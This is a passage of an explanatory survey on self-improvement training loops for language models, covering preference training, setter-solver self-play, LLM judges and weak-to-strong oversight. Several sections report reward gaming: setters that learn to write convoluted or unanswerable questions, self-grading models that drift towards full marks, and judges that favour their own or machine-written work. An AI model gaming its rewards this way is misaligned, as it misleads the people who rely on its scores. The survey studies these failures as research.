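They also had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, working through cases one by one appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These habits may well have carried over from the games to the maths, but the counts don't show that they caused the higher scores.

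### Comparing attempts at the same problem

A maths problem has no opponent, but a solver can compete with itself by attempting the problem several times. This is the idea behind group-relative training, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The group's average score replaces the expected result, and the trainer divides by the spread of the scores:

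$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a share *p* of the attempts succeed. The mean is *p* and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so

$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

With eight attempts:

| Successes | Each success | Each failure |
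|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

Training then raises the probability of every step in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for every step in an answer with a negative one. The full method also limits how much one update can change the model. Rare successes and rare failures have a large effect. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

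As the solver improves, more of its problems are wasted in this way. At a pass rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts are all successes or all failures. That share rises to 43% at a pass rate of 90% and to 92% at 99%. The solver needs problems that it gets right only some of the time, just as a game player needs opponents near its own level.

When a judge gives the scores, dividing by the spread can give noise as much influence as a real success. If the judge rates seven answers 7.0 and one 7.1, the last answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct one. Without the division, its advantage would be only about 0.09.

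### Pairs of better and worse answers

The most common way to train on a better and a worse answer is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023. For a prompt *x* with a preferred answer *c* and a rejected answer *r*, it reduces

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(c|x)}{\pi_0(c|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(r|x)}{\pi_0(r|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, β sets how much changes from π₀ count, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The loss uses the Bradley–Terry model again. Each answer's rating depends on how much more likely the answer has become since training began, and the loss falls as the ratings give the known winner a higher probability of winning.

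With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of *c* and halving that of *r* lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63. Halving the probability of *c* and cutting that of *r* to an eighth lowers it by the same amount, because the loss depends only on how much the ratio of the two probabilities changes. DPO can therefore make good answers less likely, as long as the probability of bad ones falls by a larger factor.

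Two methods from 2024 build such pairs from contests. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) treats a human-written answer as the winner and an answer from the model's previous version as the loser, then repeats the process with the new model. It needs no judge, but the training signal disappears once the model's answers resemble the human ones, so the model can't be expected to go far beyond them. Arena Learning, from Microsoft, sets the model against other language models on the same prompts, and a judge model picks the winners. When the model being trained loses, the winning answer becomes training material. This works best when some of the rivals are stronger than that model, and the strongest solver has no such rivals.

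### Can two weak models teach a stronger one?

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a strong model can learn from the difference between a weak answer and an even weaker one.

The simplest experiment counted bold section headings. A small Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word as a heading, because the model had learned to write more headings rather than to write three. With the preference reversed, it wrote 1.1, and with three headings in both answers, it wrote 6.1. Training on preferences can therefore push a model well beyond both of its examples, and may push it too far.

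The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model partway through its training. Its developers, at the Allen Institute for AI, had built the next stage from the answers of much larger models, with GPT-4o as judge, at a cost of about $10,000 for the judging alone. Geng and colleagues used two small models instead and always preferred the answer of the larger one. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks:

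| Preference pairs | Preferred model's own average | Tülu after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The small models did as well as the expensive recipe. The same approach also worked on OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which scored 55.0, compared with 54.8 using its original preference data. The crude rule of always preferring the larger model agreed with GPT-4o's choice 80.5% of the time.

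The small Qwen models are weak on average, but they are good at maths. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen 1.5B scored 41.6 and Tülu 31.2, so Tülu could have improved by imitating a stronger model. MATH accounts for about two-fifths of the gain in the second row of the table. School word problems (the GSM8K benchmark) are a better test, because Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B scored 66.2 and 39.2, both well below Tülu's 76.0. Tülu still rose to 79.8, so something other than imitation must explain that gain.

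Geng and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, and prove it for a simple kind of classifier. Picture each model as an arrow, where the angle between it and the true answer determines its accuracy. A teacher that is right 70% of the time points 54° away from the truth, and one that is right 60% of the time points 72° away. Training on their disagreements moves the student along the first arrow minus the second:

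$$\text{average update} \propto \theta_{70\%} - \theta_{60\%}$$

The cosines of those angles are 0.59 and 0.31, so the difference contains 0.28 of the true direction plus a mixture of the teachers' errors. With thousands of dimensions, random errors rarely line up with the student's own, so a small step does more good than harm, but the errors build up over too many steps. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs help a student that is right 80% of the time.

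The proof assumes that the teachers' errors point in random directions. Language models learn from much the same text, so they may well share mistakes. The difference between two teachers could then strengthen an error the student already has.

The method has limits in practice too. With pairs from seven Qwen models, from 0.5B to 72B, a larger gap in quality between the two answers helped up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then the gains levelled off. Raising the preferred answer above the level of the student model, Tülu, added little. Training Tülu to prefer Qwen 72B's answers over those of 32B or 14B made it worse. During that training, both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely. Both were better than what Tülu would have written, so it was probably unlearning good answers, which the DPO loss allows.

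The Allen Institute for AI later used delta learning in training its Olmo 3 models. The method is attractive for an improvement loop because a solver's earlier versions can always serve as weaker opponents. In the paper's closest test to this setup, an 8B Llama model was trained to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model in the same family. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while training on the reversed preference lowered it to 63.2. The gain is in the right direction, but at 0.4 points it is small enough that the test needs repeating before anyone builds a loop on it.

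## Training on problems that another solver sets

In group-relative training, a solver learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, and these make up more of a fixed problem set as the solver improves. In *D2Evo*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model for one pass over two sets of maths problems. Afterwards, far fewer problems were of medium difficulty. Many had become easy, and the model still could not solve most of the hardest ones.

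One remedy is to have a model write new problems. MathDuels and SepaRank use such problems to rank solvers, but a solver can also train on them. A round of this loop has four steps:

1. The problem setter writes a batch of problems.
2. The solver attempts each one several times, and a verifier (or a substitute for one) marks the answers.
3. The solver trains on the marked answers.
4. The setter trains as well, with a reward that depends on how the solver did.

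The setter and solver usually start as copies of the same model. As the solver improves, the setter gets less reward for the old problems, so it has to find harder ones.

### What to pay the setter

A setter that earned the solver's failure rate would write impossible problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoid this by paying nothing for a problem that the solver never solves. For a pass rate *p*, the reward is

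$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \\ 1 - p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, pay the most when *p* is one half:

$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

| Pass rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Absolute Zero pushes the setter towards barely solvable problems less strongly than it seems to, because the trainer estimates the pass rate *p* from a few attempts, and the setter earns nothing when they all fail, as they often do on a very hard problem. With *n* attempts, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ. For eight attempts, this is 0.47 at a true pass rate of 10% and 0.50 at 50%, with a peak of 0.65 at about 26%. More attempts move the peak towards harder problems, to a pass rate of about 11% with 32 attempts.

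Both rewards depend on a single solver, so they can't tell a very hard problem from an impossible one. PAIRED, a method from 2020 that designs environments such as mazes for simulated agents, uses two solvers and pays the setter the strong solver's return minus the weak solver's. Applied to pass rates, with Absolute Zero and R-Zero scoring only the weak solver, the rewards would be:

| Problem | Weak | Strong | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | PAIRED |
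|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Hard but solvable | 0% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess the coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

The strong solver's successes are evidence that the hard problem has a solution, but not that the weak solver, which fails every attempt, is ready to learn from it. PAIRED's reward also requires a stronger solver, and there is none for the best solver in a loop. A copy of the best solver with more time or better tools might serve as the stronger one.

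For some problems, a good known solution can replace the strong solver. *ACEvo* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write programs that generate maps and other programs that plan routes on them. A map generator scores higher when the planned routes are longer relative to the best known ones. On maps with 400 stops, routes from FunSearch, an earlier method for evolving such programs, were 0.7% longer than the best known on standard maps and 10.0% longer on the generated maps. The route planner that evolved against the generated maps did better on them than its rivals. On standard maps, it was slightly better than the best rival at some sizes and slightly worse at others, so most of the benefit seems to be limited to the kind of map that the generator produced.

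### Do the solvers improve?

Absolute Zero uses one model as both setter and solver. The setter writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver works out one of the three (program, input or output) from the other two. To keep the tasks varied, the setter's prompt includes some of its earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

Zhao and colleagues report average gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The tasks are all about code, but a general 7B model also gained 10.9 points in maths, and its coding version gained 15.2. Other coding models trained on verified answers to ordinary coding problems gained an average of only 0.65 points in maths.

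These figures don't separate the effect of training the setter from the effect of having more problems. R-Zero has a control for this, in which the solver trains on questions from a setter that never learns. The table gives averages over seven maths benchmarks, with three rounds of the full method:

| Model | Before | Untrained setter | Trained setter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
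| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

For the larger Qwen model, the untrained setter produced about two-thirds of the gain. For the other three, it produced a third or less, so training the setter does seem to help. (The exact sizes are uncertain, because the paper's text and tables disagree. For the larger Qwen model's gain in general reasoning, the text gives 5.1 points and the table implies 2.5.)

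Huang and colleagues ran more rounds and found that every model improved at first but eventually got worse. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the one with 4 billion peaked after three.

### When the answer key is wrong

R-Zero has no verifier. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. So *p* is the share of answers that match the most common one, which can be wrong.

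Suppose five of the ten answers make the same mistake, three are right, and the other two are wrong in different ways. The measured *p* is 0.5, so the setter earns the full reward. The question also passes R-Zero's filter, which keeps questions with three to seven matching answers. If the solver answers in the same proportions during training, group-relative training gives each answer with the shared mistake an advantage of +1 and each right answer an advantage of −1, so the solver learns to make the mistake more often.

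The filter removes questions on which the answers are scattered, many of which are probably ambiguous. The 4B model's average on general reasoning was 26.3 before training, 26.7 after training without the filter, and 31.2 after training with it. But a filter based on agreement can't catch a mistake that most of the answers share. Such mistakes should become more common as the questions get harder, which may be one reason the gains reverse.

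*D2Evo* also uses the majority answer as the answer key, but has GPT-5.2 check it. The check should remove many errors, though it makes the loop rely on a much stronger model than the one being trained.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Evolve*, use a judge instead of a key, so their loop can cover questions that have no checkable answer. A single model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, acts as setter, solver and judge, and it gained an average of 4.54% over several benchmarks. The setter's reward is

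$$r = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\text{quality} + (1 - \text{solver's average score}) + \text{format}\right)$$

where the judge gives both the quality rating and the solver's score. There is no exception for questions that the solver never answers correctly. An unsolvable question with a quality rating of 0.3 and perfect format earns (0.3 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.77. A good question with a rating of 0.9 earns the same if the solver averages 0.6 on it. Questions rated below 0.7 don't enter the solver's training pool, so the solver never practises on the bad question, but the setter still learns to write more like it.

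The judge's reward depends only on whether it writes its score in the right format. Nothing in the loop directly rewards accurate marking, so this design depends on the judge being accurate enough from the start.

For coding problems, it is safer to write the solution first. The setter in *BenchEvolver* (2026) starts from an existing problem and changes its reference solution so that the old approach no longer works. It then writes a problem statement to match and runs the new solution to get the expected test outputs. The system compares these outputs with those of a simple brute-force program that a model writes from the statement alone. If the outputs differ, the statement, the solution or the brute-force program must be wrong.

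With GPT-5.4-mini as the setter, an AI reviewer judged 97.7% of the accepted problems valid, compared with 79.3% when the setter wrote the statement first. The problems were also hard for the models that wrote them. The open model gpt-oss-20b wrote new problems and was then trained on them together with the originals. It gained 8.7 and 8.3 points on two held-out coding sets, compared with about 5.1 and 6.2 from training on the originals alone.

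### Repetitive and convoluted problems

Once a setter finds a question that earns the full reward, it can write the same question again with different numbers. R-Zero discourages this by grouping similar questions in a batch and subtracting each group's share of the batch from the reward. If 16 of 64 questions are near-copies, each loses 0.25. Without this penalty, the 4B model's maths average was 45.8 instead of 49.1. The method measures similarity by overlapping runs of words, so it may miss the same idea in different words. *BenchEvolver* instead records the kind of change used to make each problem. If a kind of change has already worked elsewhere, a new problem made with it must add more difficulty to be accepted.

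A setter can also make problems harder by making them needlessly complicated. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why gains flatten in long runs. They tested this on theorems written in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. A 7B model tried to prove each of 3,323 theorems eight times per round for more than 200 rounds.

Their setter gets one unsolved theorem at a time and writes a simpler, related one. A frozen copy of the initial model, the Guide, rates the new theorem for relevance and clarity. The reward is

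$$r = r_{\text{solve}} \times r_{\text{guide}}$$

The first factor is 1 − p, but it is zero if the solver never proves the theorem or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. Because the factors are multiplied, the setter can't make up for an ugly or irrelevant theorem by making it difficult.

Without the Guide, the setter produced many more theorems that the solver could prove, but they helped it less. More than 80% of the new theorems had long conclusions with many parts joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the originals, and the average conclusion was nearly ten times as long. Proving any one part proves the whole, so some of the difficulty probably lay in finding the part that was true. With the Guide, the new theorems stayed about as long and as simple as the originals.

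Bailey and colleagues compared four versions with ordinary training on the original theorems:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Full system | Best throughout; estimated ceiling of 67.1% solved |
| No Guide | Second best; estimated ceiling of 65.5% |
| Setter never trains | Above ordinary training, but runs out of useful problems |
| No Guide, and setter never sees the unsolved theorems | No better than ordinary training |

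The Guide clearly changes the problems, but it raises the estimated ceiling by only 1.6 points, not far above the 1.1% by which the estimate can vary. Showing the setter the unsolved theorems seems to matter more. The Guide also relied on human judgement, because the researchers read generated theorems and rewrote its instructions whenever they found a new flaw.

The solver can also stop the setter from learning. Under one common training method, the solver's answers became nearly identical from one attempt to the next. Almost every theorem then had a pass rate of 0 or 1, which gives the setter no reward. Bailey and colleagues avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of theorems that it solved at most half the time.

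The estimated ceiling of the full system was 7% higher than that of ordinary training. After 6.3 million generated outputs, the 7B model had solved more of the theorems than a 671B model in the same family did with four tries per theorem. That comparison favors the small model, which had produced about 1,900 outputs per theorem and had trained on those theorems. The results show that the loop can solve more of a fixed list of problems, which is useful in itself, but not how well the solver would do on new ones.

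### Learning the setter's habits

A solver can get better at its setter's problems without getting better at anything else. This seems to have happened in the Lean experiment when the setter wasn't shown the unsolved theorems. The setter kept writing difficult theorems, and the solver trained on them but made no extra progress on the unsolved ones.

*D2Evo* bases the setter's problems on real ones. At the start of each round, the solver attempts about 7,000 maths problems with known answers, and the system picks out those of medium difficulty for the solver. The setter writes variations on these, and the solver trains on both the real problems and the variations. As the solver improves, harder problems become medium difficulty for it and replace the old ones.

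Zhang and colleagues compared this with R-Zero, using R-Zero's public code, and with ordinary training on 19,000 real problems. The scores are averages over seven maths benchmarks:

| Model and method | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | 19,000 real problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero | 43.9 | 47.2 | 46.8 | 46.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, D²Evo | 43.9 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 51.4 | 49.3 |
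| Qwen3-8B-Base, R-Zero | 47.2 | 51.9 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, D²Evo | 47.2 | 52.5 | 53.9 | 55.3 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, D²Evo | 29.4 | 31.0 | 31.2 | 33.1 | 31.1 |

In these reruns, R-Zero stopped improving after the first round, earlier than its own paper reported. On the Llama model, it ended at 27.1, below the starting score. D²Evo improved in every round and overtook ordinary training while using fewer than 2,000 real problems, although it had to search the larger collection to find them.

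GPT-5.2's checks may explain part of that advantage. Chance may explain some too, since more than half of the 8B Qwen model's lead over ordinary training came from the AIME 2024 competition, which has only 30 problems. On general reasoning, D²Evo beat ordinary training by only 0.3 to 0.7 points.

*INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does not reward difficulty. A question may be hard because it is badly worded or paired with a wrong answer, and practising on it then does not help the solver. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) similarly criticises R-Zero's reward for measuring how uncertain the solver is but not whether a problem would teach it to use its tools.

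INFUSER pays the setter for the effect that a question should have on the solver. This requires a small set of real questions with trusted answers. Let J(θ) be the score on that set of a solver with weights θ, and let Δθ be the change in the weights from training on a new question. For a small change,

$$J(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx J(\theta) + \nabla J(\theta) \cdot \Delta\theta$$

The question helps if the last term is positive. The reward is the cosine of the angle between ∇J and Δθ. It is 1 if training on the question moves the weights in the direction that raises the score fastest, 0 if it moves them at right angles to that direction, and negative if the question is expected to make the solver worse. In the earlier example where the solver learns a popular mistake, R-Zero gives the setter the full reward, but INFUSER should give little or no reward if the mistake also lowers the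 score on the real questions.

The setter writes its questions and answers from textbook passages. With Qwen3-8B-Base, INFUSER did best on 8 of 14 benchmarks and improved on the original model by over 20% in relative terms on several of them (a rise from 10% to 12.5% would count). An 8-billion-parameter setter that kept learning also produced better results in maths and coding than a frozen 32-billion-parameter one. This fits the evidence from R-Zero and the Lean experiment that a setter should keep learning along with the solver.

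The small set of real questions came from the science part of SuperGPQA, one of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues highlight. The solver never trains on these trusted questions directly, but they determine what it does train on, so they can't serve as a held-out set. Gains on that benchmark are therefore weaker evidence of general improvement than gains in maths or coding.

### A theorem about stalling

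*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses a similar loop in which people find the hard cases. In each round, researchers train a classifier, annotators find cases it gets wrong, and organisers add those cases to the data for the next round. A majority vote of all the classifiers gives the final answers.

Suppose each classifier gets at most a share ε of its round's data wrong. The first one fails on at most ε of all cases. These failures make up half of the next round's data, so the second classifier gets at most a share 2ε of them wrong, and the two fail together on at most 2ε² of all cases. The same reasoning gives 3ε² and 6ε² for the other two pairs. The majority vote of the three classifiers is therefore wrong on at most 11ε² of cases. If ε is 1%, three rounds bring the error down to 0.11% or less.

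More rounds may not help much. According to the theorem, for any number of rounds, three or more, and any voting weights, there is a dataset and a sequence of classifiers that follows all the rules but leaves an error of at least ε²/8. If ε is 1%, that is 0.00125%. So extra rounds might improve on the first three by a constant factor, but they can't guarantee an error that shrinks faster than ε².

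This happens because the classifier forgets old failures. After many rounds, each old batch is only a small part of the data. If the data has 100 equal parts and the target error rate ε is 1%, the classifier could get an entire old batch wrong and still meet the target.

The theorem only proves that a bad sequence exists, so Shirali and colleagues also simulated the loop, with 100 runs on small photographs and 50 on pairs of sentences. In both cases the error levelled off above zero, even though they had chosen data that a classifier could label perfectly. A more complex design, with nine rounds in three groups, guarantees an error of order ε³ but cannot guarantee a smaller order.

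It isn't clear how far any of this applies to loops where a model sets the problems. The theorem assumes a fixed population of cases, annotators who find every kind of failure, and a constant ε. A setter invents problems and may miss whole areas, while an improving solver may lower its own ε. These loops also usually keep only the latest solver, with no vote, so even the guarantee of progress in the first three rounds doesn't carry over. Continuing to practise on old problems is a simple defence against forgetting. In the Lean experiment, the solver retried every original theorem in every round, and its success rate on them rose steadily.

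A related result about bad labels seems closer to the problems above. If more than a share ε of the cases have random labels, every classifier keeps failing on them, so annotators keep adding them, and they soon make up a large part of the data. A setter has much the same incentive to ask questions that have no clear answer. If the solver's answers to such a question split evenly, R-Zero gives the setter the full reward, and the question can keep earning it because there is nothing to learn.

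## Letting the judge improve along with the solvers

Some answers, such as essays and research papers, need a judge, and a loop can improve its solvers only in ways that its judge can detect. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), for example, three language models rated 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. All three gave higher ratings to accepted papers than to rejected ones. Human ratings also separated the papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters, but none of the models' ratings did. Solvers trained in a loop guided by these models might learn to write acceptable papers, but they would get no higher ratings for writing outstanding ones.

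Replacing the judge as the solvers improve could raise this ceiling, but it would make the scores harder to interpret. If a solver's score rises from 60 to 80 under a new judge, the solver may have improved or the new judge may grade more leniently. A judge that can change freely could give every answer full marks, and the loop would record a perfect result. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) lists feedback quality and independent validation among the main constraints on such loops.

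### Judges that favour familiar work

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. It's hard to measure because a strong model's answers may actually be better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using tasks where a program can check every verdict. Twelve models judged whether answers met simple requirements, such as containing no commas, or passed particular coding tests. When an answer failed a requirement, Pombal and colleagues measured how often each judge said it had met that requirement, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers.

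On the coding tests, this ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the 12 judges. GPT-5's was about 20, but 97% of its verdicts were right, so the ratio is based on fairly few mistakes. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points, enough to reorder the leading models. But four of the 12 judges were harsher on their own medical answers than on other models'. Self-preference was strongest when a judge compared two answers side by side. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

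Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that much of this apparent bias is ordinary confusion, because a model that gets a question wrong will often misjudge other answers to it too. As a control, they replaced the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer and measured how much less often the judge chose it. When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, about half of the results lost statistical significance. On one set of open-ended questions, a 7B Qwen model gave its own worse answers a 37.6% chance of winning, but only 4.9 points of that came from the answers being its own. This effect was 11.9 points for a 32B Qwen model and absent for those of 3B and below, so some real bias remains and better judges may have more of it.

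Hiding the author's name from the judge should help reduce self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made the selection. It came back when a label attributed the selection to the judge, whether or not the label was true.

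In a loop that produces papers, a judge's general bias towards machine-written work may matter more than its preference for its own work. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers scored machine-written papers above human-written ones on the same topics. When people compared the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, they preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the machine-written one in 33.3%. Fifteen pairs are too few to prove that the human papers were better, but the model reviewers had been most confident about these pairs. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites similar findings, and evidence that judges prefer answers labelled as written by a person or an expert but don't mention the label in their reasons.

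Some models also write generous reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people.

### When a model rewards itself

These biases get worse if the solver trains on the verdicts, and the clearest case is a model that grades its own answers. In 2024, researchers at Meta had a 70B Llama 2 model write several answers to each prompt, score them itself, and train with DPO to prefer the best answer to the worst. Between the first and third rounds, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard test rose from about 10% to 20%. Its answers also more than doubled in length, and the GPT-4 judge in that test tended to favour long answers, so it's unclear how much of the gain was real.

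Meta-Rewarding, a follow-up from the same year, had the model grade its own grading as well. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), an introductory survey in Chinese, the model gradually came to favour high scores when grading its own grading. Once every answer gets full marks, there are no pairs of better and worse answers left to train on.

The model's own scores rise whether or not this kind of drift occurs, so detecting it requires some answers whose quality is known independently of the model.

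### Can a weaker judge guide a stronger solver?

As solvers improve, they may overtake whoever supplies those answers. OpenAI researchers studied this in 2023 under the name weak-to-strong generalization. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They measured how much of the gap between the two models' abilities the larger one recovered:

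$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels but 72% when trained on the weak model's labels. The strong model has then recovered 40% of the gap. The strong models usually beat their weak teachers, because they already had much of the knowledge the tasks required and the labels mainly specified what to do. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, with an extra term in the loss that favored GPT-4's own confident answers over the labels. But the strong models recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to judging.

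How the weak judge errs matters as much as how often. Suppose a judge picks the better of two solvers 60% of the time on any one problem, and its mistakes are independent. A majority over 25 problems picks the right solver 85% of the time, and a majority over 101 problems does so 98% of the time. But if the judge prefers longer answers and the worse solver tends to write them, adding problems makes the majority more likely to pick the worse solver. The earlier result that two weak models can teach a stronger one relies on a similar assumption, that the teachers' errors point in random directions.

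A weak judge can also do better if the solvers help it. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two strong models argue for opposite answers to questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. The debates raised the accuracy of weaker models acting as judges from 48% without help to 76%, and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. This works only if the true answer is easier to defend, which is more plausible when debaters can quote a text than when they argue about whether a paper is original.

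### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its judge

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the judge evolve but anchor it to a fixed set of examples with trusted labels. "Red Queen" refers to a 1973 hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving just to keep up with one another.

The system uses the Huxley–Gödel Machine's search on programs that, as in Hyperagents, can edit their own editing procedure. Each program in the archive contains both a solver and a judge. The search alternates between stretches with a frozen judge, called epochs, and checkpoints where the judge can change:

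```
repeat until the budget runs out:
    search with the judge frozen, up to the next checkpoint
    compare the judge with its challengers on the anchor
    if a challenger scores strictly higher:
        make it the judge
        erase every score that depended on the old judge
return the solver with the best cautious score
```

Iacob and colleagues tried it on four main pairs of solver and judge:

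| Task | Solver | Judge | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Writer | Reviewer | Real papers with accept or reject decisions |
| Olympiad maths | Prover | Grader | Proofs with human grades |
| Polyglot | Coder | Code reviewer | Code changes that people accepted or rejected |
| DeepSWE | Coder | Code reviewer | Model-written code that passed or failed tests |

DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 long software tasks. In both coding domains, the benchmark's tests still score the coder, and the reviewer's verdict is an additional score.

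The underlying model's weights never change, so the judges improve mainly through better instructions and, on DeepSWE, better tools. The paper reviewer's original instructions were to read the paper and decide whether to accept it. One of its descendants had a list of conditions for acceptance and the warning "Do not be swayed by fluent writing alone." Later instructions for the proof grader were to list the steps a proof needs, check each one, and map the result to a mark. A subsequent edit added an instruction to accept short proofs that skip standard details, as human graders do.

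### Choosing a new judge

The system compares judges by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, much as the Huxley–Gödel Machine picks its final agent. For a judge with *S* right and *F* wrong verdicts on the anchor, the score is

$$b = I^{-1}_{0.05}(1+S,\ 1+F)$$

This is the 5% point of a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each value of the judge's true accuracy is, given only its results. The true accuracy has a 95% chance of being above this point.

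| Judge | Right on the anchor | Raw accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current judge | 70 of 100 | 70% | 62% |
| New challenger | 8 of 10 | 80% | 53% |
| Same challenger later | 80 of 100 | 80% | 73% |

The challenger loses at first and wins once it has more evidence. The current judge keeps its place in a tie.

The new judge can still turn out to be worse, but the paper limits by how much. Let *Q* be a judge's accuracy on the whole anchor, and suppose every candidate's score *b* is within η of its *Q*. Then

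$$Q_{\text{new}} \geq b_{\text{new}} - \eta \geq b_{\text{old}} - \eta \geq Q_{\text{old}} - 2\eta$$

The middle step holds because the new judge had the higher score. The error counts twice because the new judge's score could be too high by η and the old judge's too low by η. If η is 3 points, replacing the judge can lower accuracy by at most 6 points.

This guarantee is loose when anchors are small. The current judge in the table scores 8 points below its accuracy, so η is at least 8 points, and the bound would allow a fall of 16 points. In practice, the risk comes mostly from comparing candidates that have judged different numbers of examples. If they have all judged the same number, the one with the most right answers always scores highest. The bound also covers only the anchor, so it can't rule out a judge that does well on real papers and badly on machine-written ones.

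### Erasing the old scores

After the system replaces a judge, the archive is still full of scores from the old one. Suppose a writer passed 45 of 50 reviews under a lenient reviewer and then passes 2 of 10 under a stricter one. Pooling the results gives it a 78% pass rate, which would keep it near the top for a long time. Erasing the old scores gives it 20%. Test results and anchor results don't depend on the old judge, so the system keeps them.

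In a control run without erasure, replacing the judge hardly changed the order of the programs, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new orders. With erasure, the order changed permanently, although the best family of programs survived. This shows that erasure lets the new judge influence the search, but not that the new order is better. In runs with a cheaper model, reviewers reached 95.0% on the anchor with erasure and 92.9% without it, each with a margin of about 10 points.

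Those runs give stronger evidence for changing the judge rather than keeping it fixed. A fixed reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's papers, so its decisions no longer distinguished better writers from worse ones. That reviewer reached only 78.2% on the anchor. Anchor scores somewhat overstate how well the runs with replacement did, because those runs used the anchor to choose their reviewers.

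Every erasure wastes work that the search may have to repeat. A replacement after *c* evaluations can erase at most *c* scores, so the schedule of checkpoints limits the total. Iacob and colleagues double the gap each time, with checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. For a budget of *B*, the total is

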